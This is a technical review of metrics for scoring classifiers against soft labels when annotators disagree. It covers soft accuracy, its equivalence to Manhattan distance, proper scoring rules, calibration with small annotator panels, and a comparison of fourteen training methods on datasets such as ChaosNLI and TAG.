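Harju and Mesaros (2023), in *Evaluating Classification Systems Against Soft Labels with Fuzzy Precision and Recall*, had already used the same formulas for sound recordings. In a sound detection competition, the organisers turned soft labels into hard ones with a threshold of 0.5. This excluded six of the 17 kinds of sound from the evaluation, because too few segments were above the threshold. A threshold can also give a good model a low score. Harju and Mesaros constructed four data points whose labels were close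 to 0.5 and whose predictions were just on the other side of it. Ordinary F1 was 0, but soft F1 was 84 per cent. The KL divergence was lower than in another example where ordinary F1 was 100 per cent.

There are other ways to intersect fuzzy sets than taking the smaller degree. *Validation of Soft Classification Models using Partial Class Memberships* (Beleites, Salzer and Sergo, 2013) compares three rules for a classifier meant to guide brain surgeons. Suppose half the cells in a spot are cancerous and the classifier's output is 0.8 for cancer. At best, the classifier's 80 per cent includes all the cancerous cells, so the overlap is 0.5, the smaller number. At worst, it includes all the healthy cells, and the overlap is 0.3. If the two are unrelated, the expected overlap is the product, 0.4. Beleites and colleagues object that the minimum always reports the best case, which is no basis for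 deciding whether to cut out brain tissue, and they propose reporting the worst case as well.

Applied to both classes of the running example, the three rules give 0.8, 0.4 and 0.56. If the model assigned labels to annotators in proportion to its prediction, these are the shares of annotators whose labels it would match under the best possible assignment, the worst possible assignment and, on average, a random one. A soft accuracy of 0.8 is therefore the best case, and doesn't mean that the model predicts 80 per cent of annotators' labels correctly. Kurniawan and colleagues interpret it as the proportion of the judgment distribution that the model predicts correctly, which is accurate as long as it isn't read as a claim about individual annotators.

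The minimum is the right choice for scoring distributions. Kurniawan and colleagues reject the alternatives because a perfect prediction would score less than 1. The product also rewards overconfidence, which is a worse problem. If the human distribution is (0.6, 0.4), a perfect prediction scores 0.52, the prediction (0.8, 0.2) scores 0.56, and (1, 0) gets the highest possible score, 0.6.

### Items with several labels

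In a multilabel task, an item's shares needn't add up to one. In one of Kurniawan and colleagues' datasets, lawyers assign descriptions of legal problems to any of 33 areas of law. Suppose 80 per cent of lawyers assign a problem to housing, 50 per cent assign it to neighbourhood disputes, and nobody chooses another area. A model predicts 60 per cent for housing, 70 per cent for neighbourhood disputes and 20 per cent for a third area. The overlap is 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, and the lawyers' shares total 1.3 and the model's 1.5, so soft micro F1 is 2.2/2.8 = 0.79.

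The other metrics extend to this case by treating each class as a separate yes-or-no question and averaging over the classes. When there are many classes, most of these questions are easy, which inflates the average. In the example, 30 areas of law have a share of zero in both distributions, and each counts as a perfect match, so the multilabel Jensen-Shannon score is 0.995. A model that gave every area zero would still score 0.972, though its soft micro F1 would be 0.

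The multilabel Manhattan distance that Leonardelli and colleagues used for VariErr averages over classes in the same way, but the effect is much smaller because VariErr has only three classes.

### One measure with several names

The smaller of two numbers is half their sum minus half their difference, min(a, b) = (a + b − |a − b|)/2. Adding this up over the classes, and using the fact that each distribution adds up to one, gives

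Σ_c min(p(c), q(c)) = 1 − ½ Σ_c |p(c) − q(c)|

Soft accuracy is one minus half the Manhattan distance, so the two metrics always rank systems identically. The system that won the irony task in 2025 had a Manhattan distance of 0.422, which is a soft accuracy of 0.789.

Two lines of work have thus recommended the same measure. Rizzi, Leonardelli and colleagues (2024), in *Soft metrics for evaluation with disagreements*, argued for Manhattan or Euclidean distance in two-class tasks, and the LeWiDi organisers adopted Manhattan distance the following year. Kurniawan and colleagues recommended soft accuracy, which they presented as new to human label variation. Its name and derivation were new to the field, but it produces the same ranking as Manhattan distance.

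Label distribution learning, a third field, had the formula even earlier. It trains models to predict how strongly each of several labels describes an item, such as the emotions in a face. In *Label Distribution Learning*, Geng (2014) chose six measures from 41 that an earlier study had grouped by how similarly they behave. One is intersection similarity, which *Towards Better Performance in Incomplete LDL* (2024) gives as the sum of the minimums. *Enhance and Reuse* (2026) still uses all six. Intersection similarity is equivalent to Manhattan distance, and KL divergence, another of the six, ranks systems the same way as cross-entropy. Rizzi and colleagues, who cite Geng, nevertheless see essentially no overlap between the two sets of metrics.

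In multilabel tasks the link is looser. The same algebra gives

soft micro F1 = 1 − Σ |P_ic − Q_ic| / Σ (P_ic + Q_ic)

with both sums over all items and classes. The difference now counts relative to the total of all shares and predictions, which can vary from model to model, so soft micro F1 and Manhattan distance can rank models differently.

### Why the Jensen-Shannon score is higher

Kurniawan and colleagues proved that soft accuracy never exceeds the Jensen-Shannon score, using an inequality that Lin published in 1991. A guessing game helps explain why. Someone flips a coin and draws a label from the annotators' distribution on heads or from the model's on tails. A player sees only the label and has to guess how the coin landed. Guessing correctly gets harder as the model's distribution gets closer to the annotators'.

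The Jensen-Shannon score is the player's remaining uncertainty about the coin, measured as entropy in bits. Soft accuracy is twice the player's error rate with the best strategy. In the running example, that strategy is to guess "model" after "offensive" and "annotators" after "not offensive". It fails with probability (0.6 + 0.2)/2 = 0.4, so soft accuracy is 0.8. The theorem follows because the entropy of a choice between two options is at least twice the probability of the less likely one. If that probability is 0.2, for example, the entropy is 0.72 bits and twice the probability is 0.4.

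Soft accuracy and the Jensen-Shannon score can differ widely. When annotators split evenly between two labels and the model predicts (0.2, 0.8), soft accuracy is 0.7 and the Jensen-Shannon score is 0.93. Kurniawan and colleagues call the higher score potentially misleading because it is close to the maximum even though each predicted probability is off by 30 percentage points.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the Jensen-Shannon score, since neither metric can get near zero on this item. The worst possible prediction for an even split is complete certainty, which has a soft accuracy of 0.5 and a Jensen-Shannon score of 0.69. Measured from those minimums to 1, a soft accuracy of 0.7 is 40 per cent of the way from worst to best, and a Jensen-Shannon score of 0.93 is 77 per cent. The Jensen-Shannon score is still more lenient because the divergence grows roughly with the square of the error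 when errors are small. Halving a small error cuts the divergence to about a quarter, while the Manhattan distance falls by half. Good models' Jensen-Shannon scores are therefore bunched near 1, and a difference of 0.01 between two of them may matter.

Kurniawan and colleagues tested how closely the metrics agree by generating 500 pairs of random human and predicted distributions, each covering 1,000 items with 10 or 100 classes, and correlating the scores. They repeated this for nearly even distributions and for ones concentrated on a few classes. Soft accuracy and the Jensen-Shannon score correlated at 0.92 to 0.98 in every setting, while the correlation between soft accuracy and ordinary accuracy ranged from −0.03 to 0.73. Entropy correlation, which the researchers call an outlier, was almost unrelated to the other metrics (−0.06 to 0.16).

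However, they drew the predictions independently of the human distributions, so every simulated model was guessing. The correlations show whether two metrics score random guesses similarly. Real models differ in how much they have learned, and those that have learned more will probably score better on several metrics at once. The simulation is good evidence that soft accuracy and the Jensen-Shannon score measure nearly the same thing, but weak evidence that entropy correlation would disagree with them about real models.

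### Formal requirements

Rizzi and colleagues took a more theoretical approach, listing properties that a soft metric should have and checking which metrics have them. These are their verdicts for two-class tasks:

| Requirement | Cross-entropy | Manhattan, Euclidean | Jensen-Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping prediction and target changes nothing | no | yes | yes |
| The score stays within finite limits | yes | yes | yes |
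| Triangle inequality (no detour is shorter than the direct route) | no | yes | yes |
| Transitivity | no | yes | no |
| Adding the same amount to both distributions never raises the score | no | yes | no |
| A perfect match gets the best score for its target | yes | yes | yes |
| A smaller absolute error gets a better score | no | yes | no |
| All perfect matches get the same score | no | yes | yes |
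| Scaling both distributions scales the score accordingly | no | yes | yes |

Euclidean distance is the square root of the summed squared differences. The table strongly supports Manhattan distance, but several entries need correcting and some of the requirements are questionable.

A perfect prediction has a cross-entropy of 0.693 when annotators split evenly and 0.325 when they split nine to one, so a reader can't tell from the score alone how good a model is. Subtracting the entropy of the human labels gives KL divergence, which is zero for every perfect prediction. This entropy doesn't depend on the model, so subtracting it doesn't change the ranking of systems.

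A harder problem is that cross-entropy has no upper limit. It becomes infinite when a prediction gives zero probability to a label that annotators chose. Rizzi and colleagues treat its scores as finite only because software usually replaces zero probabilities with a tiny number. For the target (0.7, 0.3) and the prediction (1, 0), they report a value of 8.289, which implies a replacement of 10⁻¹². With 10⁻⁶ instead, the value would be 4.14, so the score for predictions like this depends mostly on the constant the programmer chose.

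The values printed for Jensen-Shannon divergence are actually its square roots. For (0.9, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.3), the printed value is 0.180, which is the square root of the divergence, 0.032 with natural logarithms. This square root, called the Jensen-Shannon distance, satisfies the triangle inequality. The divergence does not, because it is 1 bit between (1, 0) and (0, 1) but only 0.31 bits between (0.5, 0.5) and either of them. The table's "yes" is therefore correct only for the distance, whereas Rizzi and colleagues define the divergence.

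Researchers report both the Jensen-Shannon divergence and the Jensen-Shannon distance, so a figure is hard to interpret or compare without knowing which measure and logarithm base were used. *SHALA-LLM* (2026), for example, reports the distance with base-2 logarithms. In the running example, the divergence is 0.024 with natural logarithms and 0.035 with base 2, and the corresponding distances are 0.155 and 0.187.

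Manhattan distance fails the transitivity requirement, although the table lists it as passing. The requirement says that if prediction q is closer to the target than prediction r is, then q must also be closer to r than the target is. If half the annotators call a comment offensive and two models predict 0.4 and 0.65, their Manhattan distances from the target, summed over both labels, are 0.2 and 0.3, but the predictions are 0.5 apart. Euclidean distance fails in the same way. The requirement itself is mistaken, because two predictions that err in opposite directions should be far apart, so failing it is no reason to avoid either metric.

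The preference for Manhattan distance depends most on the requirement that a smaller absolute error should always get a better score. When nine out of ten annotators call a comment offensive, a prediction of 100 per cent is 10 points off and a prediction of 70 per cent is 20 points off. Cross-entropy and Jensen-Shannon divergence both rate the 70 per cent prediction as better, because the other one rules out a label that a tenth of people chose. A newspaper that wants to know what share of its readers a comment would offend should prefer the prediction that is 10 points off. A team that wants to know whether anyone might object should prefer the one that is 20 points off. Manhattan distance satisfies the requirement by construction, so the requirement is more a description of the metric than a test of it. (All these comparisons also treat the human distribution as exact, though it often comes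 from only a handful of people.)

### More than two classes

Rizzi and colleagues added two requirements for tasks with more classes and concluded that neither Manhattan nor Euclidean distance meets them. One is that a prediction with the right most probable class should always score better than a prediction with the wrong one. For the target (0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.8), the predictions (0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.4) and (0, 0.1, 0.5, 0.4) both have a Manhattan distance of 0.8, though only the first has the right most probable class.

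No metric can always score predictions with the right majority label above those with the wrong one and also always favour smaller absolute errors. If 60 per cent of annotators call a comment offensive, a prediction of 45 per cent has a smaller error than a prediction of 100 per cent, but only the latter has the right majority. A team that cares about both can report accuracy alongside a soft metric.

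The other requirement concerns errors spread over several classes. As Rizzi and colleagues write it, a prediction with a smaller sum of absolute differences must not get a worse score. Manhattan distance is that sum, so it always meets the requirement as written. But their examples suggest they meant that an error on a single class should count as less serious than the same total error spread over many.

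With more than two classes, Euclidean distance can rank a prediction that has no overlap with the annotators' labels above one that has some, but Manhattan distance cannot. In one of these examples, the target gives 0.3 to the fifth of six classes and 0.7 to the sixth. One prediction spreads its probability evenly over the first four classes, which no annotator chose, and another puts all of it on the fifth. The first prediction has the smaller Euclidean distance (0.91 against 0.99) but the larger Manhattan distance (2 against 1.4). These Manhattan distances correspond to soft accuracies of 0 and 0.3.

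### Effect on a ranking

To test whether the choice of metric affects rankings, Rizzi and colleagues recalculated those of the 2023 LeWiDi competition, whose four datasets all had two classes. Replacing cross-entropy with Manhattan distance changed the rank of 79 per cent of teams, by an average of 2.1 places. Replacing Manhattan distance with the Jensen-Shannon measure changed the rank of 21 per cent, by an average of 0.4 places.

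Switching from Manhattan to Euclidean distance changed 2 per cent of ranks. With two classes, it should have changed none, because both probabilities are off by the same amount and Manhattan distance is therefore always √2 times Euclidean distance. Rounding may explain the changes, or some teams may have submitted probabilities that didn't add up to one.

The large effect of dropping cross-entropy probably comes from very confident predictions. With the constant of 10⁻¹², a system that predicts (1, 0) for a comment with a three-to-two split has a cross-entropy of 11.1, compared with 0.69 for a system that ignores the text and predicts an even split. Their Manhattan distances are 0.8 and 0.2. A few fully confident predictions on contested items can therefore largely determine a team's average cross-entropy, whereas each item adds at most 2 to the total that is averaged for Manhattan distance.

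## Scoring against a small panel of annotators

Soft metrics compare a prediction with the annotators' distribution, but a test item's annotators are only a sample of the population. If the population is evenly divided over a comment, five annotators can't produce a soft label of (0.5, 0.5), so a model that predicts the even split will lose points on every such comment.

### The highest score to expect

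With two classes, soft accuracy is one minus the absolute error in the predicted share. For five people drawn from an evenly divided population, these are the possible scores of a model that predicts 0.5:

| People who say "offensive" | Probability | Soft accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or 3 | 20/32 | 0.9 |
| 1 or 4 | 10/32 | 0.7 |
| 0 or 5 | 2/32 | 0.5 |

The average is 0.8125, the highest any prediction can get. Predictions of 0.4 and 0.6 have the same average, so with five annotators this metric can't distinguish a perfect model from one that is ten percentage points off.

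The ceiling for such items rises slowly as the panel grows:

| Annotators | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest expected soft accuracy | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.96 |

Other metrics have ceilings too. The perfect prediction has an expected Jensen-Shannon score of 0.95 with five annotators.

A dataset's ceiling depends on how contested its items are. If everyone in the population agrees, the ceiling is 1 with any number of annotators. The winner of the 2025 irony task had a soft accuracy of 0.789. That would be close to the ceiling if every item had five annotators and an evenly divided population, but far below it if most items were uncontested.

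### Proper scoring rules

A low ceiling does no harm to a ranking if it lowers every model's score equally. The more serious problem is that some metrics give a better expected score to a wrong prediction than to the right one. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, review the theory of scores that avoid this. If S(P, Q) is the expected score of forecast P when outcomes follow distribution Q, and higher is better, a score is proper if

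S(Q, Q) ≥ S(P, Q) for all P and Q

A scoring rule is strictly proper if the true distribution is the only forecast that achieves the best expected score.

Cross-entropy and squared error are both strictly proper. Suppose a share p of the population would call a comment offensive, a model predicts q, and n annotators produce an observed share p̂. Cross-entropy is linear in p̂, so its average over all possible panels is simply the cross-entropy between p and q, which is lowest at q = p. For squared error, the average is

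E(p̂ − q)² = p(1 − p)/n + (p − q)²

The first term is sampling error, which is the same for every model. The second term is zero only when q = p, so if the true share is 0.7, a prediction of 0.7 gets the best expected score on both metrics with any number of annotators.

Manhattan distance, and therefore soft accuracy, favours the median of the observed shares instead. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, explains the general rule that the mean minimizes expected squared error and the median minimizes expected absolute error. With one annotator and a true share of 0.7, the observed share is 1 in 70 per cent of cases and 0 in the rest, so its median is 1. With five annotators, the median is 0.8. These are the expected scores for three predictions:

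| Metric | Predict 0.7 | Predict 0.8 | Predict 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, any panel (lower is better) | 0.611 | 0.639 | infinite |
| Squared error, five annotators (lower is better) | 0.042 | 0.052 | 0.132 |
| Soft accuracy, one annotator | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Soft accuracy, five annotators | 0.827 | 0.833 | 0.700 |
| Soft accuracy, 100 annotators | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.70 |

With a single annotator, soft accuracy is the probability the model gave to that annotator's label. Gneiting and Raftery call this the linear score and show that it is improper "despite its intuitive appeal", because it encourages forecasters to exaggerate the most likely outcomes.

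With five annotators, the exaggerated prediction gains only 0.006, and in two-class tasks the best prediction is always less than 1/n from the true share. But if fewer than about 13 per cent of people find a comment offensive, most panels of five will include none of them, so the best prediction for soft accuracy is zero. For a minority of 10 per cent, a model that predicts zero has an expected score of 0.90, compared with 0.88 for one that predicts the true share.

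The Jensen-Shannon score is also improper against a small panel, though less so. For a true share of 0.7, the prediction with the best expected score is about 0.82 with one annotator and 0.72 with five.

Gneiting uses a simulated asset price to show how misleading an unsuitable score can be. One forecaster knows the process behind the price and always predicts its true mean, while a pessimist predicts 0.05 every day. The pessimist has a slightly lower average absolute error (0.96 against 0.97), but the first forecaster has a much lower squared error (5.07 against 7.61). Gneiting recommends telling forecasters in advance which score will be used or which quantity, such as the mean, to report.

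### Readable or proper

A soft accuracy of 0.8 means that two distributions overlap by 80 per cent, which is easy to understand, but with a small panel the metric can reward the wrong prediction. Cross-entropy rewards the right prediction, but its values are hard to interpret and can be infinite. *Same Target, Different Basins* uses cross-entropy as its main metric because it is proper, with KL divergence and squared error as secondary metrics.

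Squared error is a good compromise because it is proper and never infinite. It also meets one of the requirements of Rizzi and colleagues, that swapping prediction and target should not change the score. Gneiting and Raftery cite a 1971 result by Savage that, with two classes, a symmetric distance can come from a proper score only if it is a multiple of squared error. The squaring is essential because plain Euclidean distance with two classes is a multiple of Manhattan distance and so has the same fault.

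If each item has at least two annotators, a team can also correct squared error for sampling error by subtracting p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1), which equals p(1 − p)/n on average. The result estimates the squared distance between the prediction and the population proportion p, but it is meaningful only when averaged over many items, because the value for a single item can be negative. For the comment that three of five annotators found offensive, a prediction of 0.8 gets 0.04 − 0.06 = −0.02.

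One option is to rank models by squared error or cross-entropy and to report soft accuracy beside it for readers.

### Calibration when people disagree

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

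Expected calibration error (ECE) normally counts a prediction as correct if it matches the majority label, which penalizes models for reflecting annotators' disagreement on contested items. Suppose 60 per cent of annotators find each of 100 comments offensive. A model that predicts 0.6 every time matches the majority label on all 100, so its accuracy is 1, its confidence is 0.6 and its ECE is 0.4. A model that predicts 1 every time has an ECE of zero.

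Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this on one part of ChaosNLI in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*. They scored an "oracle" that outputs the distribution of the 100 votes on each item. Its ECE was 0.25, compared with 0.14 for RoBERTa, a language model fine-tuned for the task. Because the oracle always matches the majority, its ECE is one minus its average confidence, so the winning label had about 75 per cent of the votes on average.

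They also tried temperature scaling, a common way to correct overconfidence after training. It divides a model's logits by a single number T, chosen on a held-out set of labelled items, and a T above 1 makes predictions less confident. This cut RoBERTa's ECE from 0.14 to 0.03, which is near-perfect by that measure, but raised its soft accuracy against the 100 votes only from 0.74 to 0.78. The model made fewer very bad predictions but also fewer nearly exact ones.

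Baan and colleagues propose half the Manhattan distance as an alternative and describe it as a proper scoring rule. It isn't proper with a small panel, but the distortion is negligible with 100 votes.

### Calibrating to the annotators

Temperature scaling usually relies on majority labels. In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested whether choosing T from the annotators' labels works better. They measured ECE against labels drawn at random from each item's annotators, averaged over 100 draws, so a prediction with 0.6 confidence counts as calibrated if 60 per cent of annotators agree with it. The table shows this error as a percentage for the two datasets with human annotators.

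| Dataset and model | No scaling | T from majority labels | T from soft labels | T from one annotation per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H, ResNet-50 | 4.97 | 4.29 | 1.51 | 1.45 |
| CIFAR-10H, ViT-B/16 | 4.99 | 4.48 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| ChaosNLI, RoBERTa | 27.79 | 10.55 | 3.22 | 2.82 |
| ChaosNLI, DeBERTa | 35.97 | 11.63 | 3.45 | 3.20 |

Fitting temperatures to majority labels made them too low (2.03 instead of 3.18 for the first model), which left the models overconfident. A more flexible correction fitted to majority labels did slightly worse than temperature scaling on all four models, so the problem came from the labels rather than the method.

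One randomly chosen annotation per item worked as well as the full distribution. This is plausible because cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule even with one annotator, and the researchers estimated only one number from more than 1,500 items. One annotation may still be too few to score predictions for individual items.

Tao and colleagues found that soft labels also lowered the error on two collections of skin images, from 17–25 per cent to 3–10 per cent. However, they simulated the dermatologists' disagreement on these images and made it depend only on the diagnosis, not on how difficult the image was. Their version for teams that have only majority labels softens those labels according to the model's average uncertainty. It lowered the error on the human-labelled datasets to 1.6–4.2 per cent. For one of the skin models, it lowered the error only from 17.0 to 15.5 per cent, because the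 model's uncertainty was a poor guide to the simulated disagreement.

*Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)* (Leznik, 2026) changes the calibration measure itself. For two-class tasks, SMECE compares the average prediction in each bin with the average soft label instead of the share of positive hard labels. If every item has the same number of annotators, this is the same as calculating ordinary ECE on the disaggregated annotations.

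Leznik tested SMECE on 5,000 simulated items with known probabilities. A model that predicted these probabilities exactly had a SMECE of zero and an ECE of 0.116, while an overconfident model had a SMECE of 0.076 and an ECE of only 0.040. In a similar test, ECE was lower for the overconfident model in all 1,000 repetitions. The comparison puts ECE at a disadvantage because Leznik used a threshold to turn each probability into a hard label, as a majority vote would. If the labels had been drawn at random from the known probabilities, the exact model's ECE would have approached zero as the number of items grew. The simulation also had no annotators, so it doesn't show how SMECE behaves with panels of three or five.

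SMECE should behave fairly well with a small panel, since each bin averages over many items. A bin of 200 comments with five independent annotators each contains 1,000 labels, and their average has a standard deviation of at most 0.016. But averaging also hides errors on individual items, so calibration can't replace a metric that scores each item. For example, if all annotators find one comment offensive and 20 per cent find another offensive, a model that predicts 0.6 for both has a SMECE of zero but a soft accuracy of only 0.6.

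### More items or more annotators

A test set's designers can spend 2,000 annotations on 400 items with five annotators each, or on 100 items with 20 each. The better choice depends on the metric. With cross-entropy or squared error, the difference between two models' scores is linear in the soft label. For N randomly chosen items with K independent annotators each, the variance of the average difference is

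A/N + B/(N·K)

where A reflects how much the true difference varies between items and B reflects disagreement among annotators. The budget fixes N·K and therefore the second term, so more items always help. The same reasoning applies to average ratings. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating n documents once produced more stable system rankings than rating half as many documents twice.

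Soft accuracy is different because a small panel biases the comparison, and adding items doesn't remove the bias. Moving from five annotators to 20 raises the ceiling on evenly divided items from 0.81 to 0.91. Adding items leaves that ceiling unchanged and only reduces the standard error of the average. If soft accuracy varies between items with a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error falls from 0.02 with 100 items to 0.01 with 400.

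Experiments with simulated models support large panels more strongly. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that as many as 100 responses per item can make comparisons more reproducible at the same total cost. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) looked for the fewest annotations needed to reliably distinguish two models, one whose answers came from real annotators and one with 30 per cent of its answers randomly altered. On DICES, a set of 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people rated for safety, comparing the models by accuracy required 5,000 annotations, at 40 per item, while using the mean absolute difference between distributions required only 1,000, at 100 per item. On social media comments rated for toxicity, accuracy required 2,500 annotations,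 at one per item, and the absolute difference required 1,000, at 20 per item.

A thousand annotations at 100 per item cover only ten conversations, too few to represent the range of things people say to a chatbot. The simulation also overstates the value of large panels for ordinary classifiers. Each simulated model gave as many sampled answers per item as there were annotators, so a larger panel also reduced the sampling error in the model's distribution, which a classifier that outputs probabilities doesn't have.

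Pandita and colleagues also show that an annotator's ratings aren't independent across items. Someone strict about one comment will probably be strict about the next, so the errors don't average out. When they accounted for which people had rated each batch of toxic comments, the number of annotations needed for accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500. A test set in which the same five people label every item is therefore less informative than the formula above implies.

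About 20 annotators per item, with at least 100 items, is a reasonable target for measuring soft accuracy. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) found that estimates of how polarized annotators are improved little beyond 20 annotators per item. *AltRA-Test* (2026), which proposes a test for language models used as judges, recommends at least 100 items.

### Ceilings and ranking checks

Designers can also report the ceiling, which is the best expected score against a panel of a given size, so readers know how much a score could improve. If each item has 100 votes, they can calculate the ceiling for any panel size by treating the vote shares as those of the whole population. The same calculation with only five votes per item gives too high a ceiling, because it assumes nobody would dispute a unanimous item. Nie and colleagues collected 50 new labels for such items and found considerable disagreement.

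Baan and colleagues used a human benchmark instead. They drew 20 of the 100 votes on each ChaosNLI item, treated the distribution of those votes as a prediction and scored it against all 100. Two of these simulated panels had almost identical patterns of error (a KL divergence of 0.004), while RoBERTa's pattern was far from theirs before temperature scaling (0.69) and after (0.61). The benchmark slightly favours the panels, since their votes are among the 100, but that overlap can't explain a gap this large.

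Researchers can also use ChaosNLI to test whether a smaller panel would rank models in the same order. They score the models against all 100 votes per item, then rescore them many times, each time using five votes drawn at random from each item. The share of repetitions that preserve the original order shows how reliably five annotators per item rank these models. Rankings may be more stable on ordinary data, because ChaosNLI's items are unusually contested.

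A stable ranking of models doesn't show that the labels of individual items are reliable. *Whose Gold?* (2026) found a wide gap between ranking stability and label reliability, and notes that a ranking of six models may be stable only because their scores are far apart. It could not include two of the four datasets it examined in this analysis because their creators had discarded the annotators' identities.

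## Fourteen training methods compared

Most experiments on human label variation compare a few training methods on a few datasets, and each experiment uses its own models and metrics, so their results are hard to combine. Kurniawan and colleagues trained models with 14 methods on six datasets and scored them all the same way.

### Datasets and models

Numbers of items in this table are rounded to the nearest thousand.

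| Dataset | What annotators judged | Annotators | Items | Annotations per item | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HS-Brexit | hate speech in English tweets about immigration and Brexit | trained | 1,000 | 6.0 | 2 |
| MD-Agreement | offensiveness of English tweets | crowd | 10,000 | 5.0 | 2 |
| ArMIS | misogyny in Arabic tweets | trained | 1,000 | 3.0 | 2 |
| ChaosNLI (two parts) | English language inference | crowd | 3,000 | 100 | 3 |
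| MFRC | moral sentiment in English texts | trained | 18,000 | 3.4 | 8, several allowed |
| TAG | areas of law in English texts | lawyers | 11,000 | 5.5 | 33, several allowed |

TAG, short for "Text Annotation Game", is a private dataset of texts from people who asked for help through Justice Connect, an Australian charity that offers free legal assistance, between July 2020 and December 2023. Practising lawyers marked every area of law that applied to each text. *To Aggregate or Not to Aggregate. That is the Question* (Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from the same lawyers' corpus. A hospital patient wants to go home rather than into aged care, which is a problem under both elder law and guardianship.

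The lawyers' agreement was modest, with an alpha of 0.454 on a random tenth of the texts. Kurniawan and colleagues attribute this to differences in specialization and experience, and treat all the readings as valid because the lawyers are experts. But experts also make mistakes, and the researchers didn't ask the lawyers to review their labels.

The researchers fine-tuned TwHIN-BERT, a language model pretrained on tweets, for the three Twitter datasets and RoBERTa for the others. Both models have about 100 million parameters. On the English datasets they also fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA 3 using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. They trained every model for ten epochs and repeated each training run three times.

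They tuned the learning rate and batch size of the small models by random search, picking the values with the best average over several metrics. Tuning LLaMA would have taken too much compute, so they used the software's default settings for it.

The six metrics were accuracy, macro F1, the soft versions of both, the Jensen-Shannon score and entropy correlation. Micro F1 replaced accuracy on MFRC and TAG. Kurniawan and colleagues call each combination of dataset, model and metric a setting. They count the two parts of ChaosNLI as separate datasets, which gives seven datasets with a small model and six with LLaMA. These 13 pairs of dataset and model, with six metrics each, make 78 settings.

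### The methods

This table lists the methods by their average rank across datasets, models and metrics. The majority label has no rank because it is the baseline.

| Rank | Method | What the model trains on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Repeated labelling | each annotation separately |
| 2 | Soft labels | the vote shares |
| 3 | Jensen-Shannon loss | the vote shares, with the divergence as the loss |
| 4 | Annotator ensemble, counting votes | each annotator's own labels |
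| 5 | Annotator ensemble, averaging probabilities | each annotator's own labels |
| 6 | Soft macro F1 loss | the vote shares, with one minus the metric as the loss |
| 7 | Two outputs | soft and majority labels together |
| 8 | Soft micro F1 loss | the vote shares, with one minus the metric as the loss |
| 9 | Annotator ranking, by agreement with the majority | majority labels, with weighted items |
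| 10 | Annotator ranking, by size of majority | majority labels, with weighted items |
| 11 | Largest loss | the annotation that fits the prediction worst |
| 12 | Ambiguous labelling | one copy per class that anyone chose |
| 13 | Smallest loss | the annotation that fits the prediction best |
| – | Majority label | the most common label |

The ranks aren't strictly comparable because not every method could be used on every dataset. ChaosNLI doesn't record who gave each label, so the researchers couldn't use the ensembles or annotator ranking there, and ambiguous labelling works only when each item has one class.

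Annotator ranking weights each item by the sum of its annotators' scores. In one version, an annotator's score is the share of items on which they agreed with the majority. Suppose four annotators label a comment and only the third dissents. The first three also label a second comment, and only the first dissents. The annotators' scores are 1/2, 1, 1/2 and 1, so the comments get weights of 3 and 2. The other version scores each annotator by the average size of the majorities they joined, measured as shares of the votes, which gives weights of 2.9 and 2.1. Much of the difference comes from the fourth annotator, who labeled only the first comment. The target is still the majority label, so the weight is the model's only information about how the votes on a comment were split.

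Ambiguous labelling adds a contested item to the training set once for each class that any annotator chose. The comment with a three-to-two vote becomes one "offensive" copy and one "not offensive" copy, so the best prediction is a probability of 0.5 for each class. A four-to-one vote gives the same target. On ChaosNLI, an item with votes of 98, 1 and 1 would get a target of one third for each class.

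The smallest-loss and largest-loss methods calculate the cross-entropy loss for each annotation of an item, then train on only the smallest or largest. Averaging the losses instead would be the same as training on soft labels. If the model gives "offensive" a probability of 0.8, the loss is 0.22 for an "offensive" annotation and 1.61 for a "not offensive" one. The smallest-loss method uses the 0.22 and raises the probability further, even if four of five annotators chose "not offensive", so it reinforces the model's existing prediction on contested items. The largest-loss method uses the 1.61 and lowers the probability until it reaches 0.5, where the two losses are equal.

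None of these last three methods uses the number of votes for each class, which probably explains why they rank at the bottom.

The methods that train on a metric can do so because soft metrics, unlike accuracy, change smoothly enough to have useful gradients. Kurniawan and colleagues expected a model trained on a metric to do especially well on that metric.

### Results

Repeated labelling and soft labels each clearly beat majority labels in 68 of the 78 settings. The table breaks down these wins using the exceptions Kurniawan and colleagues list. The hard metrics are accuracy (or micro F1) and macro F1.

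| Models and metrics | Settings | Repeated labelling wins | Soft labels win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small models, English, hard | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Small models, English, soft | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| LLaMA, English, hard | 12 | 7 | 6 |
| LLaMA, English, soft | 24 | 24 | 22 |
| TwHIN-BERT, Arabic, hard | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| TwHIN-BERT, Arabic, soft | 4 | 1 | 4 |

With small models on English data, both methods beat the majority-label baseline every time. With LLaMA they beat it almost every time on soft metrics but only about half the time on hard ones. Hard metrics compare a model's predictions with the majority label, which the baseline is trained to predict, so the other methods can beat it only by learning that label more efficiently. In some cases there was also little room for improvement. LLaMA trained on majority labels was already 95 per cent accurate on HS-Brexit, with about eight errors on the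 168 test tweets.

The Arabic dataset, ArMIS, is an outlier because repeated labelling beat majority labels there only on the Jensen-Shannon score. The language may not be the cause, since ArMIS is also the smallest of the datasets, has the fewest annotations per item, and gave results that varied more from run to run.

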